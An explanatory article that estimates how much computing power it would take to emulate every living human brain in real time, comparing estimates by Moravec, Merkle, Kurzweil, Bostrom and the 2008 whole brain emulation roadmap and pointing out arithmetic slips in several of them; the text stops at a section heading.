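# How much computing power it would take to emulate every living human in real time

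## What is being multiplied: people, brains and operations

The computing power needed to emulate every living human in real time is the amount needed to run a model of one human brain at the brain's own speed, multiplied by the number of people alive. It is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. If one brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion), the 8.3 billion people now living need about 8.3×10^24 FLOP/s.

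Almost all the uncertainty is in the figure for one brain. Published values run from about 10^13 to 10^43 FLOP/s, so the total for humanity runs from about 10^23 to 10^53, a range spanning a factor of 10^30. The 10^15 figure comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who judged in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Reproducing a particular brain is a different and probably harder job. The 10^43 figure is for a model that follows single molecules, one of eleven levels of detail in a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

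Carlsmith wanted the figure for one brain as evidence about when AI systems might match human abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists basic neuroscience and faster testing of psychiatric and neurological treatments among the reasons to build brain models. The total for everyone comes up when writers compare the computing capacity of machines with that of the whole human species, or ask whether a later civilisation could run whole populations of minds as software. The totals cover only brains running at normal speed, and leave out the bodies and surroundings that an emulated person would presumably also need.

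### The number of people

The UN projects a world population of 8,300,678,395 on 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The US Census Bureau, which keeps a separate series, puts the population that month at 8.2 billion in *World Population Day* (2026).

Forecasts of peak population differ more, though not by much on this scale. The UN (2024) expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau expects 10.6 billion in 2092. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University expect 9.0 billion in 2056, as the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). The highest of these forecasts is only 28 percent above the current population. World population has quadrupled in the past hundred years (Chamie, *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion*,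 2026), so even that unusually fast growth changed this factor by less than one order of magnitude.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Most estimates for one brain start from a count of its parts. The usual figure for neurons, the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals, is 86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues divide this into about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex (the folded outer layer), 69 billion in the cerebellum (a dense structure at the back of the head that takes up a tenth of the brain's volume), and less than 1 billion in the rest of the brain. At that figure, all living humans together have about 7×10^20 neurons.

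The estimate of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used the published mean, spread and range to work out that the individual counts must have been 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With only four values, Goriely's 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is wide, from 73 to 99 billion. Another group applied the same method to five women aged 71 to 84 and found a mean of 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals do not overlap. Goriely considered brain weight, sex, age and undetected procedural errors as explanations for the difference but could not settle on one.

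Roberto Lent, whose laboratory made the lower count, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He answered the complaint about sample size by stressing how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, and recommended caution in using the number. The dispute is a real one for neuroscience, but it hardly affects the multiplication, because going from 61 to 99 billion neurons raises the answer by a factor of 1.6.

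Synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another, are harder to count. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) for the whole brain, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. The most precise estimate they cite is 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, but it covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. That is about 10,000 per cortical neuron. If that estimate is right, the bottom of the whole-brain range must be too low, since the neocortex alone exceeds it.

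The last biological input is how often neurons fire. Each time a neuron fires, it sends other neurons a brief electrical pulse called a spike. In recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, often made in patients, neurons typically average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at baseline, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. These averages may not hold for the whole brain, because the recordings leave out the cerebellum, which contains four in five of the brain's neurons.

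Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives the number of spikes that arrive at synapses in the brain each second. This is 5×10^13 for 10^14 synapses and 0.5 spikes a second, and 4×10^15 for 10^15 synapses and 4 spikes a second. Taken at face value, the biology is therefore uncertain by a factor of 80, or about two orders of magnitude. The other twenty-eight orders of magnitude have to come from how much arithmetic a modeller uses for each neuron and synapse.

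### What a computer does with them

A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Nvidia's V100, a chip that Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020, performs about 10^14 of these operations a second, so ten V100s could in theory reach 10^15 FLOP/s.

FLOP/s measures only arithmetic, but a computer also has to store the model and move its numbers around, and a processor does no useful work while it waits for data. Carlsmith sets this aside by assuming enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, and warns that you can't tell from a FLOP/s figure which actual machine would do the job. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapse strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so he had the program regenerate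 the simulated anatomy at every time step.

The number of operations needed to simulate one neuron depends on the model. A point neuron model treats the whole cell as one unit that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a single voltage rises with each input and drains away in between. When it crosses the threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, derived from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre, also tracks how the sodium and potassium channels in the cell membrane open and close. It requires from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

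A compartment model divides the neuron into segments, each with its own voltage and currents, so that signals can differ between branches. Modellers have used anything from two segments to thousands, and Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five are enough in many situations. The table scales the operation counts to 86 billion neurons per brain and 8.3 billion people, assuming 1,000 operations per millisecond for each Hodgkin-Huxley neuron or compartment.

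| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s per brain | FLOP/s for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4×10^3 to 4×10^4 | 3.4×10^14 to 3.4×10^15 | 2.9×10^24 to 2.9×10^25 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 10^6 | 8.6×10^16 | 7.1×10^26 |
| Five compartments | 5×10^6 | 4.3×10^17 | 3.6×10^27 |
| 1,000 compartments | 10^9 | 8.6×10^19 | 7.1×10^29 |

These rows leave out the synapses, a serious omission for the simplest models, where thousands of synapses can easily require more computation than the neuron they feed. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, allows one to ten million operations per second for an "uncomplicated" neuron with 100 to 10,000 adjustable parameters, including synapse strengths. That is at least 25 times the integrate-and-fire figure. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies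 the report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives a still higher estimate of about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human-scale simulation, which would make 8.3×10^28 FLOP/s for humanity. Even before chemistry is included, the figures for one brain range from about 3×10^14 to nearly 10^20 FLOP/s.

The number of operations also depends on how the program schedules updates. A time-stepped program updates every element at fixed intervals, so with a one-millisecond interval, 10^15 synapses need 10^18 updates a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If each synapse receives one spike per second, that is 10^15 updates a second, a thousand times fewer. This reduction is possible only if nothing in the synapse has to be computed between spikes, which is true of simple models but much less so of detailed ones.

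Finally, real time means that the computer takes one second to simulate one second of brain activity. Without this condition, the question would have no answer in FLOP/s, because a slower computer with enough memory could do the same work over a longer period. Schons describes a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons by researchers at Fudan University in China. It had a slowdown factor of 120, meaning that each second of brain time took 120 seconds to compute. The researchers simulated about five minutes of brain time, which took roughly ten hours.

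### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish emulation from simulation, though many people use the terms interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any method. An emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal steps at a chosen level of detail.

Their example is a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and a great many brains could have written the same pages. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Schons makes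 a similar point with aircraft, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles.

The computing power required depends on whether the goal is to reproduce the brain's outputs or to emulate the brain itself. Carlsmith notes of his own figure that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way, so a system that only has to match the outputs could use a method that takes less computation. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's own steps, at whatever level of detail turns out to matter. The definition says only "at a chosen level of detail", and that choice can change the computing power required by many orders of magnitude.

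To give the term a floor, the 2025 report's authors set out criteria for a "minimal brain emulation". On Zanichelli and colleagues' website these come down to five requirements. The model must:

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate map of the synapses, known as a connectome;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons;
- work on the timescale of spikes, which is to say milliseconds.

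Their threshold for "whole brain" differs between versions. In the report it is 90 percent of the neurons, and on the website it is 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. Neither choice noticeably affects the computing power required.

Meeting the criteria only makes a model a candidate. How closely it matches a real brain has to be measured separately, and point neurons may well prove too crude. In his own essay, Schons would add to the five requirements certain cells other than neurons, modulatory systems such as hormones, and changes in wiring caused by activity, which is how brains are thought to learn. Each addition raises the number of operations, though he does not say by how much.

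No model of a human brain meets even the minimal list. The Fudan simulation had the neurons and the timescale, but its wiring was extrapolated from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, let alone synapses. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole.

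## The first totals for all humanity: Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom

Estimates of the computing power of all human brains combined go back at least to 1989, long before anyone could simulate 86 billion neurons at any speed and measure the computing power used. Some instead started from the retina, a small layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because a computer could already do the retina's job. Others started from a rough count of the signals in the whole brain.

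### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how far his computers fell short of a brain. His first attempt, which he wrote up in 1974, compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and gave about 10^12 operations per second, according to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In the 1980s he turned to the retina, because robot vision programs already did something similar. The version in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, has four steps:

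1. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each one reports differences in light over space or time in its own patch of the image, so a single image yields about a million detections of edges or motion.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second.
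4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre, the whole brain is worth 10^14 instructions per second.

For 8.3 billion people, that makes 8.3×10^23 instructions per second. An instruction may only compare two numbers or move one, so it is not quite the same as a floating-point operation, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

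The fourth step matters most, because it multiplies a fairly well-grounded number by 100,000. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his answer rose tenfold. With the current count of 86 billion neurons in the brain, against about 100 million in the retina, scaling by neurons would give slightly less than 10^12. The choice between volume and neurons therefore changes the total for humanity by a factor of more than 100. Using weight instead of volume makes little difference. In a passage in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, Moravec estimates that the brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's circuitry and rounds to the same 10^14.

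The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989). He assumed that each of the retina's million output cells does the equivalent of 100 additions, 100 times a second, which gives 10^10 additions per second for the retina. This is ten times Moravec's figure, mainly because Merkle assumed 100 updates a second rather than ten. He then scaled up by neuron count, using estimates of 10^10 to 10^12 neurons for the whole brain, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Merkle noted that this agreed well with Moravec's result, but the two calculations share a method and a starting point, so they provide little independent support for each other.

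Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of about 3×10^12 instructions per second, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which Moravec calls plausible but doesn't support with separate evidence. The same calculation would put the brain at 3×10^13 instructions per second if the efficiency were one-tenth, or about 10^15 if it were 1/300.

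### Counting signals in the whole brain

Merkle argued mainly from the brain's energy use. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps along the fibre from gap to gap. Each jump discharges and recharges a short stretch of the fibre, which behaves like a capacitor and stores ½CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. With Merkle's values of 9×10^-13 farads and 0.11 volts, one jump uses about 5×10^-15 joules. He estimated that the brain consumes 25 watts and rounded the share available for useful computation down to 10 watts. Dividing 10 watts by the energy per jump gives at most 2×10^15 jumps per second.

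To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which textbooks did not normally give. He estimated it from the roughly 100 milliseconds a person takes to recognise an image. In that time a signal travels about 100 millimetres and crosses at most 100 synapses in a row, at a millisecond each, so one jump corresponds to about one synapse. This is probably the weakest step in the calculation, because it follows a single path through the brain, whereas a neuron passes each spike to thousands of synapses. Still, his figure of 2×10^15 lies within the range of 5×10^13 to 4×10^15 spike arrivals a second implied by current synapse counts and firing rates.

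In his third method, Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10^16. Taking his results together, he put the brain's "raw computational power" at 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

He then made one of the earliest comparisons between a single machine and the whole species. Merkle wrote that a future desktop computer with 10^25 gate operations per second would have abilities equivalent to those of a billion to a trillion people. Dividing 10^25 by the ends of his range gives those two numbers. But a gate operation is a single switching of one logic circuit, and a floating-point multiplication typically takes thousands of them. If each synaptic event requires even one multiplication, the machine matches at least a thousand times fewer people.

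The best-known figure of this kind belongs to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2×10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil multiplied his 2001 estimate for one brain by 10 billion people to get 2×10^26, which he called "one Human Race capability". He predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2049, and one cent around 2059. In the appendix to his next book on the subject, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005), he lowered the figure for a brain to 10^16 and the total for humanity to 10^26, but kept the population of 10 billion and the 2049 date for $1,000. With 8.3 billion people, the totals are 1.7×10^26 for the 2001 estimate and 8.3×10^25 for the 2005 one.

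Kurzweil described his inputs as "conservatively high". His 100 billion neurons are slightly above the current count of 86 billion, but his 1,000 connections per neuron are slightly below the current range. His 200 calculations per second is far too high if it stands for spikes, because it is 50 to 400 times typical baseline firing rates. The number makes more sense as the clock rate of a time-stepped program, with an update every five milliseconds. An event-driven program with the same 10^14 connections would need only 5×10^13 to 4×10^14 updates a second.

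Kurzweil's price forecasts also assume machines built for neural-network calculations, which he expected to do them at least 100 times more cheaply than conventional computers. He equated this advantage with about six years of progress, so his dates would be somewhat later without it.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil used the total for humanity to date the "singularity", a profound disruption of human life by machine intelligence, to about 2045. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil argued that by the mid-2040s, the computing hardware produced each year would have a billion times the capacity of all living human brains. AI Impacts objects that this compares one year's production with the total stock of brains, though it thinks the error is small if hardware lasts only a few years. More seriously, Kurzweil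 expected yearly production to match all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts finds it unclear why the disruption should wait until production is a billion times greater.

### From all of human history to everyone alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote the 2008 roadmap with Sandberg, estimated how many operations it would take to simulate the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived. The estimate appears in a 2003 paper. *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity is very likely to die out before it can run detailed simulations of its own past, civilisations that reach that stage almost never run many of them, or we are almost certainly living in one. Bostrom made the estimate to show that a lack of computing power would not prevent such simulations.

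Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. He gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. But the first three factors come to 1.5×10^20 seconds of human life, so the product is 1.5×10^34 to 1.5×10^37 operations, 15 times the range he printed.

The same discrepancy appears in the earlier draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001). Bostrom used 3 million seconds for a year, about a tenth of the true number, and printed a range of 10^32 to 10^35, but his factors multiply to 1.5×10^33 to 1.5×10^36. The published version corrected the seconds and raised the printed range tenfold, but the fifteenfold gap remained.

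The slip does not affect the argument, which Bostrom says would hold even if the estimate were off by several orders of magnitude. He compares the total with the capacity of a computer of roughly the mass of a large planet, which could perform 10^42 operations per second according to a rough estimate in an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury. Bostrom wrote that such a machine could simulate all of human mental history with less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. With the corrected product, the most demanding case would take fifteen millionths.

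Bostrom's result is a total number of operations, so it can't be compared with Kurzweil's rate of 2×10^26 per second. Multiplying Bostrom's 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second per brain by the 8.3 billion people alive now gives a rate of 8.3×10^23 to 8.3×10^26 operations per second.

A machine of that size, which could run today's population in real time, would need about 600 years to simulate all of human history as Bostrom counts it, a total of 5 trillion years of individual life. The planet-sized computer could run today's population at least 10^15 times over. Bostrom also cites Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. Emulating everyone now alive would take between 830 and 830,000 of these computers, plus power supply and cooling.

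The table applies the same multiplication to each of the estimates so far, and counts every instruction, addition, nerve impulse or calculation as one operation. The totals based on events at synapses may therefore be too low, since updating a synapse may well take several floating-point operations.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second, one brain | Operations per second, 8.3 billion people |
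|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by neurons (1989) | 10^12 to 10^14 | 8.3×10^21 to 8.3×10^23 |
| Retina, scaled by volume (1998) | 10^14 | 8.3×10^23 |
| Energy of nerve impulses (1989) | 2×10^15 | 1.7×10^25 |
| 10^15 synapses, 10 impulses a second (1989) | 10^16 | 8.3×10^25 |
| 10^14 connections, 200 calculations a second (2001) | 2×10^16 | 1.7×10^26 |
| Range in the simulation argument (2003) | 10^14 to 10^17 | 8.3×10^23 to 8.3×10^26 |

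The low end of Bostrom's range is Moravec's retina estimate, so the three lowest figures in the table all depend on whether the retina is a fair sample of the brain.

### Is the retina typical?

Sandberg doubted Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He wrote that the retina is highly optimised and fairly uniform, so it could easily be a biased sample. It also has to be flat to do its job, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do considerably more computing.

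Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume, because tissues differ in structure. He said the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But a smaller ratio between brain and retina gives a smaller estimate for the brain, so by this argument Moravec's figure would be ten to a hundred times too large.

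In his reply, Moravec agreed that the retina is "untypical" and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He defended scaling by volume on the grounds that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice as large, so evolution should favour the most computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He also acknowledged that using the retina could bias his estimate in either direction. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, it may have evolved to do more computing for its volume than average brain tissue, which would make 10^14 an overestimate. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs, in which case 10^14 would be an underestimate. The exchange doesn't establish which effect is larger.

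Another commentator, Paul Hughes, thought that protein filaments inside neurons might contribute to the brain's computing and raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that his method starts from what the retina as a whole achieves, so it already includes the contribution of every mechanism inside the cells, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". This is an advantage over counting parts, at least for the retina. But if the retina does more than detect edges and motion, the figure of 10^9 instructions per second is too low, and the figure for the brain rises in proportion.

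### Matching a function and emulating a person

Moravec says his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together. It would therefore not be the computing power needed for an emulation, even if the retina were perfectly representative of the brain. Spread over the 100 billion neurons he assumed, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he says is "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". Simulating even a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes at least four times as many, before any synapses are included.

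Moravec defended this choice when Sandberg proposed counting events instead. Sandberg divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them. Assuming 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, he estimated 10^16 instructions per second. Moravec replied in the commentary that such counts are not very useful, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". That is reasonable for someone building a robot, but an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal steps as well as its results. The 8.3×10^23 total is therefore better understood as the computing power needed to do what 8.3 billion people can do.

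Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations per second is for "functional simulation of all brain regions". Simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19, according to *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He calculated this from an assumed 10^14 connections, 100 transactions per second in each, and 1,000 calculations per transaction. The result matches the per-brain estimate of about 10^19 FLOP/s on the website of the 2025 brain emulation report. For all of humanity it comes to 8.3×10^28 calculations per second, a thousand times the total from his functional figure. Kurzweil used the lower figure for his forecasts.

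Bostrom needed more than equivalent performance, because his argument is about simulated people who are conscious. He assumes that copying the brain's computational processes in fine detail, "such as on the level of individual synapses", would be enough. Moravec's programs imitate groups of a thousand neurons, so this assumption does not guarantee that a brain run at 10^14 operations per second would be conscious. Bostrom's range includes an estimate based on synapses and their firing rates, which is 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second per brain, or 8.3×10^25 to 8.3×10^26 for everyone alive. He allows that simulating the inner workings of synapses and of neurons' branches might require more computation. He also expects that much less could be needed, because much of the brain's fine structure is probably redundancy that compensates for unreliable parts. He does not estimate the size of either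 effect.

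## The 2008 roadmap: from 10^15 to 10^43 operations per second

Five years after Bostrom published the simulation argument, he and Anders Sandberg estimated the computing power needed to model a brain at increasing levels of detail. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes eleven levels and gives estimates for eight of them, ranging from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s per brain. Emulating everyone alive would therefore take 8.3×10^24 to 8.3×10^52 FLOP/s.

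The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, with invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. It is offered "only as a first draft". Sandberg co-chaired another workshop in 2023. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the organisers knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the subject since the roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues have since reviewed the field, but they still take the range of computing power a human brain might need from the roadmap.

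### Eleven levels and one formula

John Fiala, one of the participants, introduced the scale of levels at the workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. Level 1 represents the brain as a few hundred modules that process information, and level 2 as about 100,000 connected regions. Neither has a figure for computing power. Nor does level 11, which follows quantum interactions in and between molecules and which the roadmap counts in quantum bits. For the levels in between, the calculation is

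FLOP/s = number of elements × operations per update × updates per second.

Level 3, for example, models the brain as 10^8 groups of neurons with 10^13 connections between them, and tracks only the average activity of each group. With one operation per connection, 100 times a second, that takes 10^13 × 1 × 100 = 10^15 FLOP/s. The table gives the roadmap's printed factors and results, and adds the total for 8.3 billion people.

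| Level | What the model adds | Elements | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s, one brain | FLOP/s, humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 8.3×10^24 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8.3×10^27 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents along each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 8.3×10^31 |
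| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 8.3×10^34 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 8.3×10^35 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 8.3×10^36 |
| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 8.3×10^39 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 8.3×10^52 |

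The number of updates per second depends on the fastest process in the model. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of less than 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an emulation should probably resolve time more finely than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Level 4 updates once per millisecond, which only just meets that requirement. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane, open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so level 5 updates 10,000 times a second. Level 10 follows the motion of molecules in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second. These steps account for nine of the thirteen orders of magnitude in computing power between levels 9 and 10.

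Sandberg and Bostrom describe their inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". Some of the arithmetic is loose, perhaps because they mainly wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough, and a tenfold increase in the work delays their dates by only about five years. They leave out the body and its surroundings because a convincing virtual environment for all the senses would need only several hundred trillion FLOP/s. This is negligible from level 4 upwards but a substantial fraction of the 10^15 at level 3.

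### What a spiking model has to update

The row for level 4 lists two kinds of element, neurons and connections, but only one number of operations per element, ten. The formula gives 10^11 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^15 FLOP/s for the neurons alone and 10^15 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^19 for the connections, but the table lists 10^18. Carlsmith noticed that this figure seems inconsistent with the method in the rest of the table. Sandberg and Bostrom may have assumed one operation per connection instead of ten, which would give 10^18.

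Ten operations per millisecond is a reasonable estimate for a neuron. The roadmap reproduces Izhikevich's 2004 comparison of neuron models, in which the simplest spiking models take 5 to 13 operations per millisecond. But those counts cover only the cell body, and level 4 also includes synapses whose state changes. The roadmap's table on storage gives each synapse four state variables. One operation per millisecond could hardly update all four, but ten might be enough. If a program updates every synapse at every step, 10^19 operations per second therefore fits the roadmap's description of the model better than 10^18.

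An event-driven program, however, would need far less computation, as long as it can calculate at each spike how far the synapse has recovered since the last one. At one spike a second per connection and ten operations per spike, the connections need 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times as much as the neurons. Carlsmith describes a 2009 simulator by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that works this way, updating neurons at every step and synapses only when a spike arrives.

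| What the program updates | FLOP/s, one brain | FLOP/s, humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons every millisecond, connections left out | 10^15 | 8.3×10^24 |
| Neurons every millisecond, connections once a second | 1.1×10^16 | 9.1×10^25 |
| Every connection every millisecond, one operation each | 10^18 | 8.3×10^27 |
| Every connection every millisecond, ten operations each | 10^19 | 8.3×10^28 |

So two authors may well mean the same neurons and synapses even if one writes that a spiking model of the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s and the other that it takes a thousand or ten thousand times more. The lowest figure should not be used as an estimate for an emulation, because it includes the computation for the neurons but not for the connections. The choice between the other three depends on programming as well as biology. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven updating to reduce the computation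 for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, but warn that the reduction is smaller in dense networks with many spikes, where keeping track of the events becomes a large job in itself.

The ambiguity also affects the roadmap's dates. If prices followed the trend in supercomputers, Sandberg and Bostrom expected 10^18 FLOP/s to cost $1 billion in about 2008 and $1 million in 2019. With the slower trend in ordinary computers, the billion-dollar date was about 2023. The slower forecast was roughly right. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, exceeded 1.5×10^18 FLOP/s in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million. Whether that speed is enough for a real-time spiking model of one brain depends on which row of the table gives the requirement. If the model needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the Roadrunner machine at Los Alamos already had the arithmetic speed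 in May 2008. If it needs 10^19, El Capitan would run it about six times too slowly, even if the program used all of the machine's arithmetic capacity.

### Compartments, milliseconds and a misplaced exponent

Level 5 uses compartment models. The roadmap lists 10^3 operations "per ms per compartment" and 10^4 time steps a second, so each step lasts a tenth of a millisecond. If 1,000 operations cover a whole millisecond, a compartment needs 10^6 FLOP/s and 10^15 compartments need 10^21 FLOP/s. The printed total of 10^22 is correct only if each step takes 1,000 operations.

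The smaller figure has better support. In Izhikevich's comparison, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 1,200 operations per millisecond. Carlsmith, using the same comparison, gives the same rate as 120 operations per 0.1-millisecond step. At this rate, level 5 requires about 10^21 FLOP/s for one brain and 8.3×10^30 FLOP/s for humanity, a tenth of the totals in the main table.

The same row has a second ambiguity. It gives each compartment ten state variables, or 10^16 in all, but the printed result is based on the number of compartments, not variables. From level 6 onwards, the roadmap assumes 1,000 operations per variable, which would put level 5 at 10^23. The same model description can therefore give 10^21, 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP/s, depending on how one reads two of the factors.

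The number of compartments matters more than either of these. The roadmap assumes 10,000 per neuron, about one for each synapse. Modellers commonly make a compartment a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades along the fibre, so that the voltage differs by only about 5 percent between neighbouring compartments. That would allow compartments of 100 to 200 micrometres, but in neurons with many branches the short distances between forks require 10 micrometres or less. But a few compartments per neuron may be enough for most purposes, according to a review by Herz and colleagues that the roadmap cites. With five per neuron, level 5 would fall from 10^21 to about 5×10^17 FLOP/s, not counting the computation for the synapses.

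An appendix to the roadmap collects other people's estimates and ends with an unattributed calculation. It assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, at 1,200 operations per compartment, and gives the result as 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s. But the 1,200 operations are per millisecond, so the result should be 1,000 times larger, at 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^31 for humanity. The mistake is easy to miss because 1.2×10^18 is so close to the printed figure for level 4. Comparing the two would suggest that dividing every neuron into 10,000 compartments requires almost no extra computation.

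The same row gives a memory requirement of 1.12×10^28 bits, which is wrong by a much larger factor. Each compartment has four variables and ten parameters at one byte each, so 10^15 compartments need 14×10^15 bytes, or 1.12×10^17 bits. The printed number is 10^11 times larger, as if the number of neurons had been included twice in the multiplication. It also can't be right because it exceeds the roadmap's own storage estimate for level 10, which records the type, position and velocity of every molecule in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless repeat it as the upper end of the roadmap's storage range.

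The storage table is consistent with its factors for the middle levels. One brain needs 8,000 terabytes at level 4, 10,000 at level 5 and a million at level 6, so 8.3 billion people would need 6.6×10^25, 8.3×10^25 and 8.3×10^27 bytes respectively. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes (1.6×10^22 bytes) for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, which would hold about two million people at level 4 or 16,000 at level 6.

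### From chemistry to single molecules

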